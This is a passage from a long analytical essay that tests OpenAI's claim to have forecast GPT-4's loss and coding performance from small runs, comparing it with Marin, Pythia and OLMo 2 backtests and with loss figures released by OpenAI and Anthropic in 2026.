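Dividing 10^23 by 300 gives about 3 × 10^20, which fits how Marin arranged the series. It held back the best models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 operations to test the forecasts. At lower budgets, it trained models of several sizes to find the best ratio of parameters to training tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3. Some were deliberately lopsided, such as the one described in Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on only about one token of text per parameter.

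An error of 0.2 percent is impressive because cruder methods would probably miss by much more. On the invented curve from earlier sections, a run with 1/300 of the target's compute ends at a loss of 1.35. A forecaster who used that number as the prediction would miss the target's loss of 1.20 by 13 percent. A power law with no floor, drawn through runs at 1/33,000 and 1/300 of the target's compute, would miss by more than 5 percent. Real losses won't follow the invented curve exactly, but a crude method would still be very unlikely to come within 0.2 percent.

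Marin also published what a sceptic would need to check the work: the models, the code that rebuilds the training text from public sources, and the data behind every plot in its blog post, with a link to the log of each run. Someone who suspected that Marin had chosen a convenient formula could try another one on the same data, which OpenAI's readers can't do for GPT-4.

Marin then forecast the loss of a different kind of network, a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. This model had 129 billion parameters, used 16 billion at a time, and took about 10^23 operations to train. Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) reproduces part of an announcement in which Liang says that Marin launched the run about a month earlier and registered a predicted loss of 2.252. Backlist's own summary says that Marin "beat" this figure. Hall's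 *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) says that the run came within 1 percent of its prediction. If both accounts are right, the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25.

A model whose loss is lower than forecast has done better than expected, but the forecast was still wrong. A developer can beat any forecast by setting it too high, so forecasts should be judged by the size of the error in either direction. "Within 1 percent" is also much less accurate than it sounds. On the invented curve, lowering the target's loss by 1 percent would take 1.9 times as much compute, while lowering it by 0.2 percent would take only 13 percent more. If the same were true of Marin's models, an error close to 1 percent could hide an improvement, or a fault, equivalent to nearly half of the training compute.

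*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives the same margin of 1 percent for Snowball, another mixture of experts. Snowball's agreement with the target is harder to interpret because Marin changed the mix of training text partway through the run, which can change the loss even if the original forecast was perfect.

Marin's largest model is the closest in scale to GPT-4. It has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, or 12 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Marin posted a forecast on GitHub, using runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena drew attention to the forecast on September 2, 2026, and the run finished on November 5. The public could see the forecast two months before anyone knew the result, and compare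 the two afterwards. OpenAI first told readers about its forecasts seven months after GPT-4 finished training.

The forecast is for a score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on text from many sources. Open Athena described it as a "lower bound on performance" because Marin intended to keep improving the model during the run, so the forecast fails only if the model does worse than predicted. Marin changed the mix of text and twice lengthened the passages the model could take in at once. Even a perfect match would leave some doubt about the curve, since these changes could have cancelled out an error in it. This makes Delphi a better test, although its largest model is much smaller.

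These forecasts also depended on a lot of engineering. Dial wrote that registering a forecast is meaningful only if the team is confident that the network will scale predictably, and described some of the faults that Marin had to remove first. In one experiment on a small model, Dial varied the learning rate of the embedding, the table that converts tokens into numbers. At the original rate, the largest spike in the gradient (the signal used to adjust the parameters) was about 6 times the median. Raising the rate by 20 percent increased this to about 60 times, and raising it by 40 percent increased it to about 700 times. The spikes kept growing during training.

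An earlier Marin model with 32 billion parameters was trained without such preparation. Hall recalls that the team guessed at the settings, the loss began to spike, and the run finished only after major changes to the network. A curve fitted to small models would have been of little use for that run.

Hall now writes that Marin's engineers "know almost exactly what model we'll be getting" before a run begins. This claim goes further than the evidence he gives, because the registered forecasts he describes are of loss. Marin has also forecast benchmark scores, but those forecasts rest on additional assumptions.

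### A pass-rate law based on OpenAI's

OpenAI's programming forecast is harder to test than its loss forecast because few open models are suitable. For *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) needed a model family with many sizes, many saved stages of training (checkpoints) and a known amount of training text for each. Pythia was the only public family they knew of that qualified. Llama 3 did not qualify, even though Meta had published a lot about it.

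The experiment used eight Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, trained on up to 300 billion tokens. The researchers took eight checkpoints of each size, leaving out some that earlier work had identified as abnormal, which gave them data across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They tested these checkpoints on 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. They took the shape of their law from the GPT-4 report but added a floor:

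−log(pass@k) = E₀(k) + C₀(k) / C^α(k)

Here C is training compute, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems. E₀ is the floor, C₀ sets the size of the part that compute can remove, and α sets how fast that part falls as compute grows. All three depend on k.

The choice of k matters because weak models seldom solve a problem on the first try. A model that succeeds on 1 percent of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1 percent, but a pass@100 of 63 percent. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@100 is 1 percent, and it takes k = 10,000 to reach 63 percent. With a large k, researchers can measure progress in models that would otherwise seem to have no ability.

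On GSM8K, the fitted curve changed considerably as k, the number of attempts per problem, increased. With one attempt, the floor on the negative logarithm of the pass rate was about 2. If the logarithm is natural, more compute could never raise Pythia's pass rate above about 14 percent. Models trained on other data do far better than that, so the floor can't be a property of the problems. The floor fell to roughly zero by about 100 attempts. The exponent α rose from 0.121 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000. Halving the part above the floor takes about 300 times more compute at the lower exponent and about 6 times more at the higher one.

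For the backtest, the researchers forecast the performance of the 12-billion-parameter model trained on all 300 billion tokens, which had used about 2.16 × 10^22 operations. They fitted the law only to checkpoints below a compute limit, measured the forecast's error, and repeated this with other limits. With 1 or 100 attempts, the forecasts became reliable once the largest checkpoint in the fit was within a factor of about 100 of the target model's compute. With 10,000 attempts, it had to be within a factor of about 30. When the fit used only smaller checkpoints, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

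Forecasts described here as "reliable" can still have sizable errors in the pass rate. With 1 or 100 attempts, the error levelled off at about 10 percent of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate were 2 percent, a forecast with that error would be either 1.4 or 3.0 percent. With 10,000 attempts, Schaeffer and colleagues say only that the error levelled off below 100 percent. This may be less serious than it sounds, because the pass rate over so many attempts can be close to 100 percent, where a small difference in the rate is a large percentage error in its logarithm. For example, forecasting 96 percent when the true rate is 98 percent would be an error of about 100 percent on this scale.

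The researchers tried two other laws. In one, they replaced compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens. This law fit the full set of checkpoints more closely, but its error was comparatively large for the checkpoint that used the most compute. Its forecasts became reliable within 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude, about the same distance as before. As with the Chinchilla formula, fitting the available runs more closely did not clearly improve the forecasts.

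The other law uses the probability that a model gives to the reference solution, a correct worked answer supplied with each problem. Its constants were much more stable, settling near their final values even when the researchers used only checkpoints trained with up to about five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. This suggests that the relation between the probability Pythia gives to a reference solution and its chance of producing a correct solution changes little as the model grows.

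A stable relation does not by itself give a forecast over five orders of magnitude, because the law requires the large model's probability for the reference solutions as an input, and a developer who hasn't trained the model yet would have to forecast that too. The law's errors in predicting pass rates were also broadly similar to those of the others, slightly lower for few attempts and slightly higher for many.

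### Pythia's limits and GPT-4's

OpenAI's programming forecast extended to a model trained with at least 1,000 times as much compute as its small models, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' compute law became unreliable beyond a factor of about 100. For Pythia, a factor of 1,000 would mean forecasting the 12-billion-parameter model from checkpoints that took roughly as much compute as training the 14-million-parameter model on the same text. But OpenAI's conditions differed in several ways, most of which made its forecast easier.

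The biggest difference is probably the choice of problems. OpenAI removed those that its small models never solved and sorted the rest by difficulty. Schaeffer's group chose problems at random, so its set mixed easy ones with others that small models had almost no chance of solving. Performance on such a mixture can improve in stages, as models solve first the easy problems and then the hard ones, and a single power law may fit that pattern poorly.

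The two laws also use different averaging methods. OpenAI took the logarithm of each problem's pass rate before averaging, while Schaeffer's group averaged the pass rates first. If a model solves one problem on 90 percent of its attempts and another on none, the Pythia measure is the negative logarithm of 45 percent, or 0.80, but OpenAI's is infinite. The Pythia method can therefore include hard problems, though it is less sensitive to improvement on them.

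OpenAI's formula has no floor, which left one fewer constant to estimate, and the floor is often the hardest one to estimate from small runs. Omitting it helps only if the floor really is zero, and OpenAI's miss on the easiest problems might be a sign that it wasn't. In the Pythia data, the floor almost disappeared at 100 attempts, but the forecasts did not extend any further. However, the researchers were still fitting a floor at that point.

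Another difference is that many of the Pythia results came from models partway through training. A checkpoint saved early in a long run has not had the full decline in learning rate that a finished run gets, so it usually performs worse than a model whose training was scheduled to end there, which can distort a curve drawn through the checkpoints. OpenAI avoided this problem if it used only finished models, as it says it did for the loss forecast.

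Pythia also provides little data for long-range forecasts. Its checkpoints span about five orders of magnitude of compute, so a forecast across three must rely on the bottom two, where the models are so small that their mathematical ability is barely measurable. OpenAI could have used much stronger small models. By Epoch AI's estimate, a thousandth of GPT-4's compute is about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly what the largest Pythia model took. The entire Pythia experiment may therefore fall within the range of OpenAI's small runs.

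The Pythia test is more lenient in one respect, because Schaeffer's group already had the target's result and had fitted the law to all the checkpoints before trying to forecast any of them. OpenAI did not have that advantage if it registered its programming predictions when it says it did.

The Pythia study neither refutes OpenAI's programming forecast nor gives it much support. But it shows that such a law can fail when extrapolated by a factor of 1,000, so outsiders shouldn't assume that OpenAI's method would work as well on new problems or for a new model.

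### Forecasts of multiple-choice scores

In December 2024, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues also tested a version of the two-step method that Meta described for Llama 3, which predicts a model's loss on the correct answers and then converts that loss into a score. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, they used it to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on about 5 trillion.

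The researchers trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with the same design and mix of text as the targets. They used four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each size on four amounts of text, from 1 to 10 times Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters. All 16 runs together used less than 1 percent of the compute for the two targets. The largest run used about 1/80 of the smaller target's compute and 1/200 of the larger target's, so the researchers extrapolated much less far than OpenAI did.

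The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter model on all eight tests. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Test | Forecast | Actual | Miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 51.3 | 51.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 82.1 | 83.0 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 59.9 | 61.6 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a description) | 85.3 | 83.2 | 2.1 |
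| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | 77.6 | 74.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.9 | 48.6 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.2 | 87.2 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 52.7 | 63.8 | 11.1 |

For both target models, the forecasts for the first four tests were within about 2 points of the actual scores. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. The researchers had left out two more tests because scores on them did not rise steadily across the ladder, so these results come only from tests that looked suitable in advance.

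Bhagia's group had its largest miss on ARC-Challenge, where it underestimated the scores of both models by more than 10 points. Meta demonstrated its method on the same benchmark and reported only a slight underestimate. The two results don't contradict each other, because Bhagia's group posed the questions differently and Meta could draw on its larger Llama 2 models when converting loss into accuracy. Still, they show that success on one benchmark can reveal little about the method in general.

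Bhagia and colleagues traced the ARC errors to both steps. The first step predicted too high a loss on the correct answers, and the second predicted too low a score for any given loss. Both errors lowered the forecast, so they added up. Scores on the two ARC tests also varied more between neighbouring checkpoints, which made the target score less certain.

The first step fit the small models closely, with an average error between 0.2 and 1.2 percent, depending on the test. The average error in the same kind of loss was 5.2 percent for the smaller target model and 6.6 percent for the larger. The fit to the small models alone would therefore have made the forecast seem far more reliable than it was.

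A cruder method would also have done better than the ladder for the larger target. Using the 7-billion-parameter model's actual scores as forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter model would have missed by about 1.8 points on average, less than half the ladder's 4.2. The comparison is unfair to the ladder in one respect, since the 7-billion-parameter model took about 40 percent as much compute to train as the larger one and the ladder took about 1 percent. But when a developer announces that it predicted a benchmark score within two points, readers should ask how well they could have guessed it from the previous model's score.

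Marin used a similar two-step method to forecast Delphi's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, the programming test in OpenAI's report. Delphi's model card gives a numerical error only for loss and refers readers to a blog post for the benchmark projections. According to the card, scores stay near chance below about 10^21 operations, even while the model's probabilities improve smoothly. Marin converted the probabilities into scores with a curve fitted to models outside the Delphi series, so the factor of 300 describes only part of the forecast.

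*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests two reasons why benchmark forecasts are unreliable. First, average loss hides useful information, because a model can improve greatly on the tokens that matter for a task while the average barely moves. Second, performance scales too differently from task to task for any simple family of formulas to fit them all. The paper proposes training a neural network to forecast performance from the losses on individual tokens. If the second reason is right, OpenAI's power law could work well for short Python functions and fail on many other abilities. Lourie, Hu and Cho found irregular scaling in most of the cases they examined, which also supports the second reason.

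### How plausible the GPT-4 forecasts are

The next table compares the main open tests with OpenAI's claims. It uses Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4's compute.

| Forecast | Extrapolation factor | Compute of largest target (FLOP) | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, school mathematics | Reliable up to about 100 | 2 × 10^22 | About 10 percent of the negative logarithm, for 1 or 100 attempts |
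| OLMo 2, eight multiple-choice tests | About 80 and 200 | 4 × 10^23 | 0.3 to 11.1 points |
| Delphi, loss | 300 | 10^23 | 0.2 percent |
| GPT-4, loss | At least 10,000 | 2 × 10^25 | None |
| GPT-4, programming | At least 1,000 | 2 × 10^25 | None |

These results make OpenAI's loss forecast plausible. It extrapolated at least 33 times further than Delphi's, but, as the invented example showed, the effect of random errors in the small runs need not grow nearly that fast. The greater risk is a change at larger scale, such as a fault that appears only in very large runs or a bend in the curve. Marin's forecasts show that careful engineers can avoid such problems up to at least 10^23 operations, even with only about ten full-time staff.

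However, Marin was working about four years after OpenAI trained GPT-4 and could use published advice on adjusting the learning rate and other settings as models grow. Its success shows that an accurate forecast is possible now. OpenAI had to make its forecast in 2022 and extrapolate further, though it had far more money and perhaps unpublished methods. None of the open loss tests described here comes close to GPT-4's combination of scale and extrapolation factor, so they can't establish whether OpenAI's error was nearer to 0.2 percent or 2 percent.

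The programming forecast is less certain, but OpenAI chose favourable conditions for it. Delphi's scores rise above chance only at around 10^21 training operations. The largest of the small models in OpenAI's programming test may have used about 20 times as many, which would have let OpenAI measure pass rates directly. This could also be why it used larger models for the programming forecast than for the loss forecast. OpenAI also filtered the problems and allowed many attempts at each, so a good result on one group of about 25 problems is believable. A claim to have predicted GPT-4's abilities in general would be much harder to reconcile with the ARC misses and the Pythia backtest.

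## The loss figures released in late 2026

In 2023 OpenAI showed GPT-4's loss on the company's own code only as a point on a plot. In November 2026 OpenAI's Pachocki published the number, together with the losses of earlier and later models, and proposed that developers agree on limits to further development based partly on this measure. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve. Both were writing about how to pace AI development, but their figures also allow a partial test of what OpenAI wrote in 2023 about predicting GPT-4's performance.

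### What OpenAI disclosed

The figures are for base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of Pachocki's post, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8. Pachocki also wrote that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that he expected further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70.

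The unit is probably nats per token. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the measure on OpenAI's chart uses natural logarithms. This is the usual convention, though the explanation comes from him, not OpenAI. The table's conversions to bits and probabilities are based on this unit.

| Model or level | Nats per token | Bits per token | Probability of the correct token (geometric average) |
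|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 40% |
| Model with the mathematics results | 0.76 | 1.10 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 1.01 to 0.98 | 50 to 51% |

Loss fell unevenly across the models in between. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) describes OpenAI's graph as showing nearly the same loss for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, dropped substantially between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and was lower still for an internal model.

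Larsen and colleagues summarise four difficulties that Pachocki listed with using loss to set limits. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they aren't tied to evaluations anyone can act on, they miss progress made after the text-prediction stage, and their floor is unknown. The floor is presumably the irreducible loss, the constant c in the formula that OpenAI fitted for GPT-4. If OpenAI still doesn't know it after four more years of training models, the value it used for GPT-4 was probably only the number that best fitted the small runs. Such a number can forecast one model well enough and still be a poor guide to much larger ones.

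In 2023, OpenAI cited competition as a reason for withholding GPT-4's details. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the losses gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. The release weakens the competitive case for keeping GPT-4's small runs private, because their losses would reveal how well OpenAI's methods worked in 2022, which is much less useful to a rival than knowing the loss OpenAI's newest model achieved.

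### The acceleration in 2026

Two days after OpenAI's release, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the 13 models for METR. They plotted loss against release date and, leaving out OpenAI's internal model, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR now puts the acceleration at roughly four- to tenfold, depending on how the trend is fitted. Such a wide range is unsurprising with so few models on each side of the break.

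Over nine months, the earlier rate would lower the loss by 0.017 and the later one by 0.117. Extending the 2022–2025 trend to November 2026 would therefore have produced an error of 0.10, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is evidence against forecasting loss from dates, but not against OpenAI's method, which uses compute. If a company suddenly trains a much larger model, its loss can fall far below the trend over time and still match its scaling law exactly.

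One explanation for the break is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining (the text-prediction stage) for two years. It cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and then trained several progressively larger models in quick succession. The poster doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks any other explanation must do better than this one, and criticises METR for omitting it.

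Anthropic's curve gives this account mild support. According to Techkoll, METR later said that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was relatively flat. If new industry-wide methods were the only cause, the two curves should have bent by more similar amounts. But the companies used different test texts, and Anthropic may have adopted the same methods earlier.

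If OpenAI's pretraining did stall, the large runs from that period would be a good test of its forecasting. Either results from the small models indicated that a large run would disappoint, or OpenAI's forecasts were wrong. But the graph covers models that OpenAI released, plus one internal model, so an abandoned run would probably not appear.

### Could the shape be an artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, worried that the graph's shape might come from how OpenAI measured loss. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admitted it had little held-out data.

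A small dataset makes each measurement noisier, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a drop of this size. Suppose the dataset contains 100,000 independent tokens and the penalty varies between them with a standard deviation of 2 nats (both figures are invented). The standard error of the average would be 2 divided by the square root of 100,000, or about 0.006 nats, which is about a twentieth of the fall that METR's line gives for the nine months after February. The true error would be larger, because real code repeats itself and its tokens aren't independent. But every model was tested on the same text, and passages that are unusually hard for one model tend to be hard for the others, so much of the noise cancels when comparing models. A systematic problem would be more serious, such as test code leaking into the newer models' training data.

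The change of tokenizer is one possible source of systematic error. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, but OpenAI switched to o200k for GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which tends to raise the loss per token. If it cut OpenAI's code into 5 percent fewer tokens (an invented figure), a model that predicted the whole text exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. That difference equals two years of progress at the rate before 2026.

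An uncorrected switch would therefore make the flat stretch after GPT-4 look flatter than it was. In this example, correcting for it would lower METR's ratio from about seven to roughly four. But the acceleration would remain, because OpenAI introduced the new tokenizer in 2024 and the rapid fall began in 2026. The tokenizer could explain that fall too only if OpenAI had switched again, this time to shorter tokens.

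Ord also objected to the choice of code as the test text, because developers have focused more on code when training recent models, which may therefore have improved much more on code than on language in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against this from 19 open models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web text, code and miscellaneous data, using only text from after the models' training cutoffs and correcting for their tokenizers. The results on the three kinds of text correlated strongly.

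This weakens the objection but doesn't eliminate it. Models that differ so much in size will tend to rank similarly on almost any text, and a shift of a few hundredths in favour of code could go unnoticed. Ivanov also used three datasets for each kind of text and found that results on individual datasets did not always correlate as strongly. OpenAI's graph uses only one small dataset.

### Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic

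OpenAI's figures can't be compared with Anthropic's, even if OpenAI's own trend is sound. David Manheim pointed this out on the day of the release, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token.

Suppose OpenAI's tokenizer cuts a text into 1,000 tokens and Anthropic's cuts it into 1,200. If each company has a model with a total loss of 800 nats on the text, the two models predict it equally well, but OpenAI would report 0.80 nats per token and Anthropic 0.67. Someone who compared these figures directly would conclude that Anthropic's model had already passed the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, while OpenAI's was still well short of it.

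Several OpenAI employees replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right that the arithmetic is easy, since dividing the total loss by bytes of text corrects for differences between tokenizers. But the companies would also need to use the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily build a shared dataset. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that the figures are useful even without one, because the change from one model to the next within a company matters most at first. This is true for tracking progress, as long as the company keeps its text and tokenizer fixed or corrects for changes.

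Using loss to set a limit would also give developers a reason to make their models' loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to some tokens that occur, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual tokenizer or training method was a subtler version of it. OpenAI had no such incentive in 2022, when a loss above the forecast would have suggested that something had gone wrong.

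### What loss does not capture

OpenAI's figures are also unusually direct evidence that predicting a model's loss is not the same as predicting its ability. GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4 but was far more capable, so even a perfect forecast of its loss would not have shown the difference.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares a similar pair, GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The scores are probably on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks that Kaplan compares with loss in his post. If so, the 22-point gap equals about three years of progress at the rate Ivanov found among open models with equal loss, 6.9 points a year.

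Kaplan drew the same lesson from Anthropic's experience, writing that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased capabilities while barely changing the loss, Techkoll reports. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. In Lorica's account, one drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Another is that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

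The 2026 acceleration in loss does not appear in broad measures of ability either. Neither METR's capability index nor Epoch's has a break at that point, according to a METR research note of 5 December that Techkoll describes. The note suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. Progress in this skill could have raised benchmark scores before 2026, while loss was nearly flat. If OpenAI's later gains came more from pretraining, the scores could have kept rising at a steady rate even though their main source had changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

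Pachocki nevertheless wrote that developers should expect "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. At METR's post-February rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. In the passage Manheim quotes, Pachocki wrote "I don't know what those capabilities will be" and added that developers might not be testing for them yet.

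This forecast is better than OpenAI's 2023 forecasts in that it is public and dated before the result. But almost any impressive new model could seem to confirm it, and a disappointing one wouldn't clearly refute it, because the model might have transformative abilities that nobody had tested for. Outsiders also can't tell when a model reaches 0.70 on OpenAI's code. To make the forecast testable, Pachocki would have to name a task that models at 0.76 fail and say how well a model at 0.70 should do on it.

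Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, responded to the graph by writing that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Nobody can verify a claim about everyone, and people outside OpenAI could hardly have made such predictions on a scale they had never seen. OpenAI's staff could have, and the company had promised in 2023 to register predictions "across various capabilities" before large training runs. OpenAI could answer Yudkowsky by publishing even one earlier prediction that linked a particular loss to a particular ability. The 0.76 figure doesn't answer him, because Pachocki connected it with mathematics after the results had arrived.

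### Comparing GPT-4's two figures

Two figures for GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code are now public, a value of 0.91 released in 2026 and a point at roughly 1.2 bits per word on the 2023 plot. If they agreed, they would at least support the position of GPT-4's point on that plot. Comparing them requires knowing the unit of the 2026 figure, how many tokens OpenAI counted as a "word" in 2023, and whether both losses were measured on the same code.

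The table converts 0.91 into bits per word under four sets of assumptions. It includes a ratio of 1.3 tokens per word because that is typical of English prose, though code often needs more.

| Unit of the 2026 figure | Meaning of "word" in 2023 | GPT-4's loss in bits per word |
|---|---|---|
| Nats | One token | 1.31 |
| Nats | 1.3 tokens | 1.71 |
| Bits | One token | 0.91 |
| Bits | 1.3 tokens | 1.18 |

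The closest match, 1.18, relies on the less likely assumptions. Log-perplexity is usually in nats, and the caption to the 2023 plot refers to code tokens, so "word" probably means token. The likelier assumptions give 1.31, which is 0.11 bits above the reading from the plot. That difference is about 0.08 nats, as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the 2026 figures.

Testing on different code could easily account for the discrepancy. The overfeed.news summary refers to OpenAI's "current main evaluation dataset", which suggests that the company has used others. No conversion can correct for a change of dataset, because some code is easier to predict than other code. OpenAI could settle the matter by measuring GPT-4 on both datasets, or by confirming that they are the same.

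For now, the comparison can't confirm or refute the 2023 figure. It does make some gross errors less likely, since a GPT-4 loss of 3 nats in the 2026 release would have been hard to reconcile with the plot. But even an exact match would confirm only GPT-4's actual loss. OpenAI claimed that its prediction came close to that loss, and the 2026 value of 0.91 was released without a predicted value.

The new figures add some support to OpenAI's account of testing its models on its own codebase, since the company has now produced a series of these measurements going back to GPT-3.5. If it switched to the current dataset after 2023, it must have kept the GPT-4 base model and retested it.

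### Final losses without forecasts

A plot of final losses against release dates does not show whether OpenAI's forecasts were good. Two developers that each released three models on the same dates, with final losses of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.76, would publish identical plots even if one had forecast 0.91, 0.85 and 0.76 from small runs and the other had forecast 0.85 for all three.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham discuss what additional data would help them interpret OpenAI's figures, and Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That plot would show whether the drop in 2026 came from larger runs or from more efficient methods, which would help to test gw's explanation. It would be less useful for checking the GPT-4 forecast, because OpenAI changed its methods between 2022 and 2026 and its finished models therefore don't belong on a single scaling curve.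 If GPT-5.2 matched GPT-4's loss with much less compute, that wouldn't be evidence for or against the accuracy of the curve that OpenAI fitted in 2022.

Anthropic's curve has the same limitation. McCandlish gave an upper limit of 10^26 operations for most of 2026's Claude models, which is far too loose to place any of them on a scaling curve.

Readers would still need the small runs, the fitted curve and the dated forecast to test the 2023 claim. OpenAI could show these to an outside evaluator in confidence, but the public might still learn little. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

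## What outsiders can check and what only the developer's records could show

OpenAI says it forecast GPT-4's final loss from smaller training runs. Checking this claim requires separate evidence about the small runs, when and how OpenAI made the forecast, and GPT-4's final loss. Readers who treat the match between the forecast and the final loss as evidence of a good method also assume that nobody adjusted the forecast later and that OpenAI reported all its forecasts, including any that failed.

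Outsiders can check some of the arithmetic from the published plots, but they need OpenAI's records to check nearly everything else. If nobody outside the company can confirm when it made the forecast, a record created later can't confirm the date either.

### An outsider's forecast of GPT-4

People outside a company can't see its small training runs, but they can make their own forecasts from public information. Stephen McAleese did this for GPT-4 in February 2023, a month before its release. He also wrote the retrospective mentioned earlier, which described some of the predictions as fairly accurate.

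To estimate GPT-4's training compute, McAleese assumed that OpenAI had used between 2,000 and 15,000 processors for one to six months, which gave a median of 5.6 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's estimate is almost four times as high. He then assumed a model with 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens of text, and put these numbers into the formula that Hoffmann's group had published for Chinchilla, which gave a loss of 1.87 nats per token. He used a straight line relating the losses of older models to their scores to forecast that GPT-4 would score 79.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent.

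McAleese's forecast missed by 7.0 points, while repeating the previous record of 75.2 percent would have missed by 11.2. Some of his error probably came from his guess about OpenAI's hardware, because a higher compute estimate would have raised his forecast.

McAleese calculated his error as 8.1 percent of the true score. A reader objected that McAleese had expected GPT-4 to get 20.6 percent of the questions wrong, about 50 percent more than the 13.6 percent it actually got wrong. Both calculations are correct, and the reader could make the second one only because McAleese had published a number. McAleese also listed his wrong predictions, such as that GPT-4 would accept only text.

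McAleese's loss forecast is much harder to judge. He read GPT-4's loss from OpenAI's report as about 1.2 bits per word and divided by 0.693 to get 1.73 nats. One bit is 0.693 nats, so he should have multiplied, which gives 0.83. The wrong answer looked plausible because it was fairly close to his forecast of 1.87.

The right answer, 0.83, doesn't contradict the formula McAleese used, even though that formula has a floor of 1.69 that no amount of compute could get below. The formula describes DeepMind's training text, split up by DeepMind's tokenizer, while OpenAI's figure is for its own private code. For the same reason, a conversion error of more than a factor of two didn't contradict anything else McAleese knew. The GPT-4 loss of 0.91 that OpenAI released in 2026 is just as hard to check on its own.

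McAleese was unsure of GPT-4's true loss and assumed 1.85 for his chart. He got that figure by working backward along his straight line from the model's MMLU score of 86.4 percent. He therefore compared his forecast with another estimate rather than with a measurement on the same text.

### Recovering data from a published plot

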